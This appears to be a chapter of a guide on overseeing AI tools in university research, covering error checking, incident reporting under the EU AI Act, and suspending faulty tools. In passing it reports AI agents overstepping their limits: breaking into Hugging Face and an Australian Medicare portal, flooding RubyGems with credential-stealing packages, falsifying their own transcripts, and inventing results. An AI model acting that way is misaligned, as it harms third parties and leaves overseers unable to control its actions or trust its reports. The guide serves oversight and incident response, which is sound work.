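In risk-based sampling, people check the outputs most likely to be wrong. The screening service gives each abstract a score, so a reviewer could read the 300 exclusions closest to the pass mark. If these contained a quarter of all the wrong exclusions, the reviewer would find seven or eight normally and about 18 after the fault, an easy difference to notice. But some faults produce errors with scores far from the pass mark, which this method misses. For example, a safety filter might block abstracts about overdoses, and the software might record each blank answer as a score of zero. A risk-based sample also can't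 show how many errors there are in total, so it makes sense to check a small random sample as well.

In double screening, two people, or a person and a tool, judge every abstract independently. At the 13% error rate estimated for a single human screener, a person who reread all 11,000 exclusions would still miss about nine of the 72 lost papers. The real number is probably higher, because an abstract that confuses the tool may be badly written and confuse the person too. Double screening finds far more than checking any sample, but it saves almost no time, so it is easiest to justify for reviews that will guide treatment.

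A second AI can read every excluded abstract for very little money, and people then need to read only those on which the two systems disagree. It would recover about 65 of the 72 lost papers if it independently recognised 90% of relevant abstracts, but at most 36 if it shared half of the first system's errors. In the orthopaedic study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3 both gave answers that were not fully correct in about 16% of the fields for harder kinds of information. Comparing two answers reveals an error only when they differ, so some of these errors could pass unnoticed. Using a model from another provider and hiding the first system's decision from it should reduce the number of shared errors, but finding out by how much requires testing both systems on the same abstracts.

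AI checkers are less reliable at judging whole papers. Kirgis and colleagues had the agents submit their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But the reviewers mixed serious flaws with trivial ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. One external tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited its recommendations in their final reports. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, but since both papers were bad, this does not show that it would recognise a good one.

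*What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on accepted conference papers. Between 42% and 83% of the AI reviewers' concerns matched nothing the official reviewers had raised. Many of these may have been legitimate, but one AI reviewer called a paper fatally flawed because of a counterexample it had invented.

AI checkers do better when they can compare a claim with its source. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check and caught all five.

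### Does human review protect research or shift the blame?

The case for human review is that people with the right knowledge and access find errors that matter and can stop a bad paper. Some judgements also can't be checked against a set of correct answers. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, could not have used a test set to decide whether an agent's question was interesting or whether it was justified in inferring a general rule from a few failures.

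The opposing argument is that an institution often adds a reviewer to have someone to blame. A tired reviewer with a deadline and no access to the tool's records has only the illusion of control that Gaube and colleagues describe. The institution can say that a human checked the output, the provider can point to its advice to verify everything, and the reviewer is blamed for an error they had little chance of finding.

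Whether a reviewer is responsible for a missed error depends mostly on whether they could realistically have found it. ACL holds authors responsible for confirming that every source they cite exists, which seems fair because an author can search for 50 titles in an afternoon. Holding the same author responsible for papers that a screening service wrongly excluded would be unfair unless the author had the list of exclusions and time to read a useful number of them. A librarian who carefully reads a random sample of 300 excluded papers has less than a one-in-three chance of noticing a problem, so whoever chose that sample size is more responsible for the missed papers than the librarian.

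## Reporting faults and incidents

Suppose a doctoral student on a review team notices that the screening service has excluded a large drug trial that clearly belongs in the review. The trial could be one of the 30 relevant papers that the service misses even when it works normally, or its exclusion could be the first sign that recall has fallen. The student can't tell which, but the library can by using its baseline and fixed test set. For that to happen, the student has to know whom to tell and think that one odd exclusion is worth mentioning.

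### From the first person to everyone affected

The student's report should go first to the tool's owner, who can read the logs, repeat the test and switch the service off. Suppose the student writes to the owner on 24 February 2027, about three weeks after the service last passed its test. The owner runs the test set again, and the service finds 352 of the 400 relevant abstracts, or 88%, well below the alarm limit of 366. A second run gives almost the same result. The problem now concerns every team that has used the service since it last passed the test.

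Those teams should be warned next, before the provider has replied. The library's register lists three, and each can hold back its results while the owner investigates. A mistaken warning would delay them by a few days, but a late one might arrive after a team has submitted a paper.

The provider needs a fault that it can reproduce. A message that the model "seems worse" will probably get a standard reply, whereas an engineer can test a report that includes 48 missed abstracts, the exact prompt, and the old and new answers. Published abstracts are easy to share, but if the fault involves patient records, the university has to find an example that shows the same fault without revealing anyone's data. If the university bought a finished service, its report goes to the service company, which then has to persuade the model's provider. The owner should ask for a case number and a reply date, and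 should tell the student what happened, since people who never get an answer are less likely to write again.

An authority has to hear only in certain cases, most of which involve harm to people, critical infrastructure or personal data.

### What to write down and what to save

The student can start with a two-line message saying which abstract was excluded and why the exclusion looks wrong. A long form would discourage people who are unsure whether they have found a fault. The owner then completes the report.

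| Item | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Time | Trial excluded on 22 February; student noticed on 24 February; service last passed its test on 1 February |
| Version | Snapshot name, prompt version and software version, all apparently unchanged since January |
| Inputs | The excluded trial and the 48 missed test abstracts, with the exact text sent to the model |
| Outputs | Score and decision for each abstract in both test runs, and the bare model's answers |
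| Effect | Recall of 88% instead of 95%; cause unknown |
| Affected work | Three reviews with about 33,000 exclusions since 1 February, none published yet |
| Actions taken | Who suspended the service, warned the teams and wrote to the provider, and when |

"Cause unknown" is an acceptable entry in a report. If the owner guesses and writes "model update", readers may stop looking for other causes, such as a broken filter.

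In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, list what outsiders would need to know about such a case. Several of their questions also apply to more ordinary faults: how long it took to detect the problem, whether anyone had seen something similar before, how quickly the organisation alerted those affected, and whether any of the harm is continuing. A busy owner will most easily skip the question about earlier warnings, even though two other students may have noticed missing trials in the same month and told nobody.

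If the provider of a hosted model fixes a fault overnight, the library can no longer observe the faulty version. The owner should therefore save the test results before doing anything else, ideally from several runs, which are better evidence than one. The owner should then stop any automatic deletion of logs and put a copy where the people who maintain the tool can't edit it. Nobody should change the prompt or the pass score until this is done.

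An agent's own account of its actions is weaker evidence than records the agent can't write to. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own transcripts, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). A laboratory that investigates an agent should therefore also save such records, for example network logs and the instrument's run history.

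### Faults, near misses and serious incidents

The same error can be a fault, a near miss or a serious incident, depending on how far it gets. Suppose a team planning a drug trial uses an AI tool to copy doses from earlier papers into a table, and the tool sometimes reads micrograms as milligrams.

- **Fault:** a researcher spots the wrong unit while checking the table, before anyone has used it.
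- **Near miss:** the dose reaches the trial protocol, and a pharmacist catches it the day before the first participant is due to receive the drug.
- **Serious incident:** a participant receives the dose and needs intensive care.

The tool is identical in all three cases. A university that investigates only the third will discover the fault after it has affected a patient, although it could have discovered it earlier and with less harm by investigating either of the first two.

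Institutions also need a level between a near miss and a serious incident, because a fault can damage research without injuring anyone. No standard scale exists for research tools, but one like the following would be adequate. The time limits are suggestions, and any shorter legal limit replaces them.

| Level | Meaning | Who must hear | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fault | The tool performs worse than expected, with no known harm | Owner, then the provider | Next working day |
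| 2. Near miss | Harm was likely, and luck or a late check prevented it | Also every team using the tool | Same day |
| 3. Incident | Harm to research, data, equipment or money | Also the head of research and any affected funder or journal | Same day; outside bodies once the facts are clear |
| 4. Serious incident | Death, serious injury, or harm of similar weight to people's rights, property, infrastructure or the environment | Also the ethics committee and any competent authority | Immediately |

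The owner should choose the level by the worst plausible outcome and lower it later if the facts allow. The fall in recall is a level 1 fault when the student first writes, but it becomes level 3 if one of the three teams has already published.

### What Article 73 requires

Article 73 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems. A tool that copies numbers out of papers is unlikely to be a medical device and is not on the Annex III list, so the dose error would probably not fall under Article 73 even if the participant died. The trial's safety rules would still require a report.

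For systems that are high-risk, the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

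The provider reports to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products) in the country where the incident occurred. It must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit for a death is 10 days, and the provider must report even if it only suspects that the system caused the death. The limit is two days for a critical infrastructure case or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several member states. A provider that lacks the full facts may send an incomplete report first.

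After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the notification.

Article 26(5) requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it must follow Article 73 itself. For example, if a university buys a system to rank applicants and finds that it has put everyone with a foreign school certificate at the bottom, the university is the deployer and must tell the supplier at once. If the university's own staff built the system, the university is the provider and must report to the authority.

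That example might still fall short of the threshold. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that the draft makes infringements of rights reportable only if they are significant and large-scale, and one university's admissions round may not be large enough. The draft is broader about faults in the system itself. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* lists misclassifications, downtime and significant drops in accuracy among the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction. The screening service's fall in recall would fit that description, but it does not directly lead to any of the four outcomes, and the service is not high-risk.

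Article 73 required the European Commission to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. In a later work plan, which EOC reposted, it promised the guidance during 2026. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft after the July 2026 amendment, and no final version appears to have come out by early December.

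In that amendment, the European Union kept the wording of Article 73 and the deployer's duty but redirected some reports. A company that develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it now usually reports to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, instead of a national authority. The same applies to systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

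The starting date of the reporting duty in Article 73 is as unclear as that of the monitoring duty in Article 72, which is in the same chapter. EU AI Act's *Article 73*, an online copy of the article, gives 2 August 2026, but on the most natural reading the duty would not apply to anything until the high-risk rules start in 2027 and 2028.

Even after 2028, Article 73 requires providers of medical devices to report only infringements of fundamental rights, because medical device law already covers deaths and injuries. If tumour-finding software missed a growth and a patient was seriously harmed, the provider would report it under the device rules.

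### The separate duty for the most powerful models

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have their own duty under Article 55 to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a separate template for these reports and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

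The Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems and fits models badly. Bastians and Herbosch use the Hugging Face attack to show this. Nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed, which leaves "serious harm to property". In the Act, property seems to mean physical objects, so an attack on a company's servers might not count. The Commission's guidelines and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI has signed, fill this gap by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but neither text binds a court.

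The Code also gives "without undue delay" some numbers, which closely follow Article 73.

| Event | High-risk system (Article 73) | Model with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
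| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

It is also unclear how far the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally, since it mainly covers models on the EU market. An unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. MLex (2026) describes a debate among lawmakers and lawyers over whether the Act's exclusion for testing before release still applies once a model has escaped the test and attacked a real company. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Bastians and Herbosch suspect that legal uncertainty partly explains why OpenAI did not report the May incident.

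In November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

This channel is unlikely to help researchers much. A bug that made a popular model misread tables for a month could damage thousands of papers without meeting any definition of a serious incident. Even the incidents that providers do report go to the AI Office, which has no general duty to tell universities.

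### Data breaches and the OECD's framework

The rules for reporting personal-data breaches are much firmer, and they already apply whether or not a tool is high-risk. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the organisation responsible for the data must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours, so a university should check which limit is in force.

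For a research tool, the responsible organisation is usually the university, not the AI company. A company that processes data on the university's behalf has to tell the university about a data breach without undue delay, and the university then deals with the data protection authority. The duty to report depends on what happens to the data. The university has days to act if interview transcripts leak from a transcription service, but it will probably have nothing to report if the service leaves out every tenth sentence and the research reaches a false conclusion.

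The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, is a list of questions that governments and companies can use to describe AI incidents in the same way. It carries no deadlines or penalties. The OECD also defines "hazards" as events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so. Article 73 of the Act has no equivalent category, so it does not require providers to report these near misses. The Commission wants its own reports to match the OECD's where possible, which would let a provider describe an event once for both.

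Public databases also collect incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds them in news reports, and the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, accepts submissions from anyone and links each incident to published accounts. Both work well for events that make the news, but a seven-point drop in a screening service's recall does not get reported there. A librarian who searches these databases and finds nothing has therefore learned very little about the tool. Review teams would get more use from a shared list of confirmed faults, kept by an organisation they already trust, such as Cochrane, than from another general database.

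### Where a researcher can report

Universities already have several offices that take reports of problems, but each was set up for a particular kind.

| Channel | What it usually handles | Would it act on the screening fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | Risks to the people who take part in research | Only if the review affects participants, for example by setting a trial's dose |
| Research integrity office | Suspected fabrication, falsification and plagiarism | Only if somebody knew about the fault and hid it |
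| Funder | Breaches of grant terms and major changes to a project | Only if the fault delays or changes the funded work |
| Journal | Errors in submitted or published papers | Yes, but only once there is a paper |
| Security team | Intrusions, malicious software and leaked data | Only if an attack caused the fault |

The dose error would reach the ethics committee quickly. In the United States, for example, federal rules require prompt reporting of unanticipated problems that put participants or others at risk. The integrity office is poorly suited to handling most tool faults, because US policy, like most others, does not count honest error as misconduct. A researcher may also hesitate to write to an office that mainly investigates colleagues.

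Faults in literature tools are the most likely to be missed by all of these channels. Suppose a commercial search tool loses one publisher's journals from its index for six weeks. Searches still return plausible but shorter lists of papers, and the company restores the journals without telling anyone. The tool is not high-risk, no personal data leaked, nobody attacked it, and no researcher did anything wrong. Unless the contract requires it, the company has no obvious duty to tell its users. By the time a journal editor might ask about the search, the authors no longer remember which week they ran it. Faults in coding assistants can go unreported in a similar way. If an assistant makes the same statistical mistake in forty laboratories, each laboratory sees one small bug and fixes it.

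The simplest arrangement is a single address for reporting problems with any AI tool, run by someone responsible for passing the reports on. Researchers then don't need to know whether a fault concerns ethics, security or data protection. If the tool is in the register, the report goes to its owner. If somebody pays for the tool privately, the library or research office has to take the owner's place, because otherwise nobody will compare the many small bugs that users report.

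### A research agent in an Australian Medicare portal

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) describes an incident in June 2026, when OpenAI's research team asked an internal AI research agent to review literature and data on public spending on medicine. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public files. By late September, investigators had found no evidence that it reached personal information.

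Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of official emails and messages.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
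| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

More than half of the 97 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, or at least before it had written anything down. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. The portal's operators had not noticed it either. Only better monitoring, not a reporting deadline, would have shortened this part of the delay, because such deadlines start when an organisation becomes aware of the incident.

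The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI had documented an intrusion into a government system and had not told the government. The Code of Practice's five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have run out by 17 August at the latest, though it is unclear whether any European duty applied to a breach in Australia. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office.

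The email was fairly good. It explained how the model had got in, what it had read and what OpenAI had found no sign of, and it offered a briefing with supporting evidence. But it described a "security vulnerability", and OpenAI sent it to an address meant for tips from the public. Staff took almost 36 hours to see it, and a weekend then passed before they began to validate it. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, criticised the delay and the choice of a general mailbox.

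A university can easily avoid that last problem by exchanging named incident contacts with each supplier when it signs the contract, including a phone number for urgent matters. The first line of a report should state whether somebody has found a weakness or the tool has already done harm.

### Compulsory, voluntary and confidential reporting

The case for compulsory reporting is that companies know far more about their systems than anyone else and have reasons to keep quiet. Arnold and Llerena add that voluntary reporting penalises honesty, because companies that publish details attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

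Compulsory reporting rules only help with the incidents they cover, though. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but three of the four categories apply only after someone has been injured or the damage is enormous. The fourth requires developers to judge catastrophic risk, which they can rarely do with confidence. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends that California list observable events instead, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, and add near misses. For the same reason, a failed monthly test is a far better trigger for a report within a university than a judgement that the tool has become unsafe.

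The best-known alternative comes from aviation. In the United States, pilots and controllers can report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before the aviation regulator sees the reports. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. People probably report to NASA in large part because it can't punish them.

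Denmark's experience suggests that reporting can be both compulsory and confidential. A 2001 law required air traffic controllers to report losses of separation and similar events, and protected them from punishment except in cases such as gross negligence. Reports to Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year under the law. Greater danger could hardly explain so large an increase, so controllers must previously have left most events unreported. The figures show that the authorities learned about more of what was going wrong, but not that flying became safer.

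Incidents can go unreported because staff don't recognise them as reportable. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' incident reports with a review of the records of patients covered by Medicare, the American insurance programme. The hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed patients. Staff had not considered most of the missing events reportable, and often regarded them as ordinary complications of treatment.

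AI research tools are more like the hospitals than the control towers, because a researcher rarely notices a missing paper, while a controller usually knows when two aircraft have come too close. Protecting people from blame is still worthwhile, especially for a student whose report may delay a supervisor's paper, but a university also has to tell its researchers what a fault looks like. An instruction such as "Write to us if the service excludes a paper that you know is relevant" would have prompted the student in the example to report the fault, but "Report all AI incidents" probably would not have.

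## Suspending, repairing and restoring a faulty tool

Soon after the student's message, the owner of the screening service knows that it finds only 352 of the 400 relevant test abstracts, but not why. Getting back to a service that people can rely on takes six steps:

1. Confirm the alarm by repeating the test, so that nobody stops work over a chance result.
2. Limit the harm by stopping the tool, or the part of it that seems faulty.
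3. Find the cause.
4. Repair or replace the faulty part.
5. Retest the whole tool, including the parts that worked before.
6. Restore the tool, with a named person's approval.

The first two steps sometimes have to change places. The library can repeat its test quickly, so it loses little by confirming the fault before it stops anything. A laboratory that suspects an agent of ordering the wrong reagent should stop the agent first, because the next order may go out while people are still checking the last one.

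### Ways to stop a tool

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists as an outcome, Manage 2.4, that an organisation has the mechanisms and responsible people to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that does not perform as intended. NIST's accompanying advice, copied in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, explains that superseding a system means bypassing it. The advice also covers single components, according to *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a summary by the American privacy group EPIC. An institution can therefore often stop part of a tool without stopping all of it.

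NIST does not say who should order each kind of stop. The last column of this table is one reasonable arrangement.

| Way to stop | When it suits | Main weakness | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable one function | The fault seems to affect one subject or feature | Other functions may share the fault | Owner or deputy |
| Return to an earlier snapshot | The fault began with a new version, and the old one is still available | The old version's own faults come back | Owner, if the approver has already accepted that snapshot |
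| Require approval of each action | An agent's work is useful, but nobody trusts it unsupervised | People tire and approve by habit | Lead researcher or owner |
| Revoke an agent's access | The agent has gone beyond its limits, or an attacker may control it | Jobs already submitted may keep running | Owner or security team, at any hour |
| Halt laboratory equipment | People, samples or instruments are in danger | Stopping at the wrong moment can create a new danger | Anyone present |

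Requiring approval of each action is slow. The agent in the dye campaign made 465 tool calls, so approving every call would have taken almost eight hours at a minute each. Requiring approval only for actions that use up material or are hard to undo would have left a manageable number of decisions. During its longest stretch without a message from the researcher, the agent submitted only 13 samples.

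To revoke an agent's access, the laboratory has to know what the agent can reach. An agent may hold separate keys to a shared drive, a cloud account and an instrument, and closing its chat window does not cancel them. Listing the keys in the oversight plan saves time. Someone also has to cancel the agent's queued jobs and stop any subordinate agents it has started.

The laboratory has to decide in advance what a safe halt means for each instrument, because switching equipment off is not always the safest option. Cutting the power to a heated reactor, for example, may also stop its stirrer and cooling, and the mixture can then overheat. For some instruments, a safe halt will mean finishing the current run and accepting no more samples.

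### Who may stop a tool and who may restart it

It makes sense to let many people stop a tool but only a few restart it. Stopping a tool by mistake usually wastes some time, but restarting one that is still faulty exposes everyone to the fault again, after the institution has assured them that the tool is safe.

Any researcher can stop using the screening service for their own review, but only the owner or deputy can switch it off for every team, because other people's deadlines depend on it. In a laboratory, a student who sees a robot arm moving towards a colleague should be able to halt it without permission. The student's supervisor may be annoyed by a false alarm, so the rule must be in writing and the supervisor must have agreed to it.

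Whoever stops a tool should record the reason in one sentence, and the tool's owner should review the decision by the next working day. Without that review, a tool can stay off for weeks because nobody feels entitled to switch it back on.

### Why a university cannot bring back a hosted model

A university can keep the old version of ordinary software and reinstall it if an update goes wrong. It cannot do this with a hosted model, because the weights are on the provider's computers and the university has only an access key and a model name. Its records of prompts, settings and answers describe how the old model behaved, but the university cannot use them to recreate the model.

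The university can therefore go back only to a snapshot that the provider still offers. Even an older snapshot may show the same fault if the provider now runs all its models behind the new filter. In the screening example, the snapshot's name never changed, so requesting it again returns the faulty version.

The university can adapt its service to the changed model, move to another model, or screen by hand until the provider reverses the change. An institution that kept a copy of an open-weight model can restore the original files, even if a hosting company has changed the version it serves.

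### When a pause is worth its cost

The owner often has to decide whether to pause a tool before knowing if it is faulty. A simple rule is to pause if continuing would take more staff time on average. Suppose a pause would take 40 staff hours, and continuing to use a faulty tool would lead to 800 hours of rework. If *p* is the chance that the tool is faulty, continuing leads to an average of 800*p* hours of rework. Pausing is worthwhile when 800*p* is more than 40, that is, when *p* is more than 5%.

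People tend to overestimate how much evidence this takes. Suppose the library estimates from its records that the service is faulty in 2% of months. With the fault, it misses 72 relevant papers per review instead of 30. A report of a missed paper is therefore about 2.4 times as likely if the service is faulty, and each such report multiplies the odds of a fault by that amount.

| Evidence | Chance of a fault | Does the rule favour a pause? |
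|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | No |
| One report of a missed paper | 4.7% | Not quite |
| Two independent reports | 10.5% | Yes |
| One failed test on 400 relevant abstracts, with no reports | 91% | Yes |

One report is almost enough to justify a pause, and two are more than enough. But the library can rerun its test within the hour, so after the first report it should do that before deciding whether to pause the tool. The rule is more useful for tools that take days to test.

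An owner who follows the rule will often seem to have overreacted. When the chance of a fault is exactly 5%, the owner will find nothing wrong in 19 out of 20 pauses, on average. Those 20 pauses take 800 hours, the same as the rework avoided by the one pause that finds a fault.

#### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that nobody would find the fault without a pause. In the example, three teams submitted about 36,000 abstracts in 23 days, and the service excluded about 33,000 of them. At 30 seconds per abstract, screening by hand takes about 13 hours for each day of the pause, so 40 hours covers three days. Rereading the excluded abstracts at the same rate takes about 12 hours for each day of faulty use, so 800 hours of rework corresponds to more than two months of faulty use.

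If the owner can investigate in three days while the service keeps running, the pause can avoid only about 36 hours of rework. Even if the fault is certain, that is less than the work the pause creates. The sensible choice is then to queue new abstracts until the owner has an answer, since this delays the teams only briefly and adds almost no work.

The 800 hours should also include only rework that the pause can still prevent. This leaves out rereading the exclusions that the service has already made, which is needed whether or not the tool is paused. If a pause could prevent only half of the 800 hours, the threshold would rise to 10%. The threshold also rises if the investigation might miss the fault, since the tool would then go back into use unrepaired.

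The calculation also changes if the owner can stop only part of the service. Suppose the suspicion mostly concerns reviews of overdose treatment. Disabling the service for those reviews loses 10 hours and would avoid 600 of the 800 hours, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 1.7%. Stopping everything else loses another 30 hours to avoid the other 200, which is worthwhile only above 15%. If the chance is between those two figures, the owner should disable the service for overdose reviews and leave the rest running.

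#### Where the rule fails

The rule counts every loss as hours of rework, but rework cannot replace a tissue sample that an agent has used up or reverse the harm to a patient who has received the wrong dose. For such cases, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) quotes NIST's advice that deployment should "cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed" if severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent. A laboratory facing such harm should stop the tool without estimating *p*.

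Adding up hours also hides who is affected. A review team loses time during a pause, but if it carries on and publishes a wrong conclusion, the harm falls on patients who had no part in the decision. The team therefore has a reason to underestimate *p*, so somebody outside it should make the estimate.

Pausing a tool can be dangerous. If an AI tool controls the temperature of an incubator full of living cells, switching it off without a replacement may destroy the experiment. The laboratory then has to weigh the irreversible loss from switching the tool off against the irreversible loss from leaving it running, and it cannot measure either in staff hours.

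### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires a stop function and imposes duties to repair and to suspend, but only for high-risk systems. These rules do not cover the screening service, but they would cover the ranking system that a university buys and then finds is putting every applicant with a foreign school certificate at the bottom.

Article 14 concerns the system's design. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. AESIA reads this as requiring a way to deactivate the system, a procedure for doing so, or both. In an admissions office, a safe state might mean that the system produces no new rankings, staff can still open every application, and no rejection letters go out automatically.

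According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer such as the university must suspend a system if it has reason to consider that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The university does not need proof, so a credible pattern in the rankings should be enough. The article also requires overseers to have the necessary authority, which is hard to reconcile with making them wait for a committee.

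The provider's duty is broader because it applies even if nobody is in danger. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has reason to consider that its system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers people, the provider must also investigate the causes, together with the deployer that reported the problem, and notify the authorities.

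#### Withdrawal and recall

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines withdrawal and recall differently. **Withdrawal** prevents a system that is still in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. **Recall** applies to a system that deployers already have, and aims to get it back from them, take it out of service or disable its use.

Suppose a company discovers that its tumour-finding software misses growths on images from one brand of scanner. A withdrawal stops new hospitals from obtaining the software, but hospitals that already have it can keep using it. A recall covers those hospitals too. If the software runs on the company's servers, the company can disable it everywhere. If it runs on the hospitals' own computers, each hospital may have to switch it off, and the company needs an accurate list of them.

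#### What the authorities can do

Under Article 79, a national authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system endangers people must evaluate it. If the system does not comply with the Act, the authority must order the responsible company or institution to correct, withdraw or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 79* page gives a maximum of 15 working days for this, or less where product law sets a shorter limit. If the response is inadequate, the authority must itself restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system in its own country. The measure counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another country's authority objects within three months.

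artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* gives 2 August 2026 as this article's starting date, well before the duties in Articles 14, 20 and 26 begin to apply. Authorities therefore have the power to act before most of the requirements that they would enforce. Until then, an authority may find a ranking system unfair and still struggle to identify a provision of the Act that it breaches.

The responsible authority also depends on who built the underlying model. In the 2026 amendment, the European Union gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also built the model. The office has the same powers as a national authority and can impose daily penalties on a company that ignores its orders. A university that only uses such a system still answers to its national authority.

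The Commission can also request measures against a general-purpose model itself, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling it, according to *Article 93*, an online copy of the provision at compliance-ai-h.pages.dev. A recall could disable every research tool that runs on the model, including tools that work well, which is another reason to have a fallback.

A university that has built its own service on a hosted model can complain to the European Commission about the model's provider. But the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts only complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, such as missing documentation, and a seven-point fall in recall is not in itself a breach.

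### Working without the tool

In *Human review*, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests what to do while a tool is off. Its suggestions include a fallback for when reviewers doubt a system's competence, an agreed "stand in" time during which the fallback operates while developers fix the fault, and a switch to hybrid or manual work. The ICO lists these as options, not requirements, and wrote them for systems that make decisions about people, but they suit research tools equally well.

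The stand-in time is the most useful of these ideas because it makes people plan for a repair that takes longer than expected. Suppose the three review teams still have 12,000 abstracts to screen. Screening them by hand takes 100 hours, or two weeks for five readers who each give ten hours a week. The library could hold the abstracts for three days, then start hand screening with an agreed limit of two weeks. If the service still fails its test after that, the director of research has to decide whether to pay for more reading, buy another tool or postpone some reviews. Without a limit, the readers tend to keep doing the extra work and nobody makes that decision.

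The service could still rank the abstracts by score, and reviewers could read all of them in that order. They would reach most of the relevant papers in the first few days and could start requesting the full texts, though they would save no reading time.

NIST likewise includes non-AI alternatives in its framework, and advises having contingency plans for failures in other companies' systems that an organisation considers high-risk. A screening service for treatment reviews should probably have such a plan even if it isn't formally classified as high-risk.

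### Finding the cause

To find the faulty component, the library should change one thing at a time and rerun the test after each change. It first tests the service exactly as it was when it failed, then the bare model with the saved prompt, then the full service with another snapshot, and finally the full service with its previous software version. If it changed the prompt and the snapshot together and recall recovered, it would not know which change had helped, and might keep one that did nothing.

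Suppose the bare model also finds about 352 of the 400, so the library has to ask the provider. Barrett and colleagues recommend that responsibility for a task go to the organisation with the best access to information and the greatest ability to act. Here that is the provider, since only its engineers can see what they changed. Suppose the provider replies on 3 March that it began serving a quantised version of the snapshot on 10 February to save money, and that it does not intend to go back.

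Root-cause analysis identifies the component that failed and examines why the fault reached users and lasted as long as it did. The quantised model explains the fall in recall, but not why the university learned of the change from a student two weeks later. The contract may have required notice only of new snapshot names, and the library may not have been running a daily change detector on the bare model. If the library fixes only the model, the next silent update will probably take as long to find.

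Some investigations will end without an answer, because the provider does not reply or the fault disappears. The owner can still restore the service if it passes a full test, but should test it more often for a while, because a fault that disappeared by itself can return.

### Repairing and retesting

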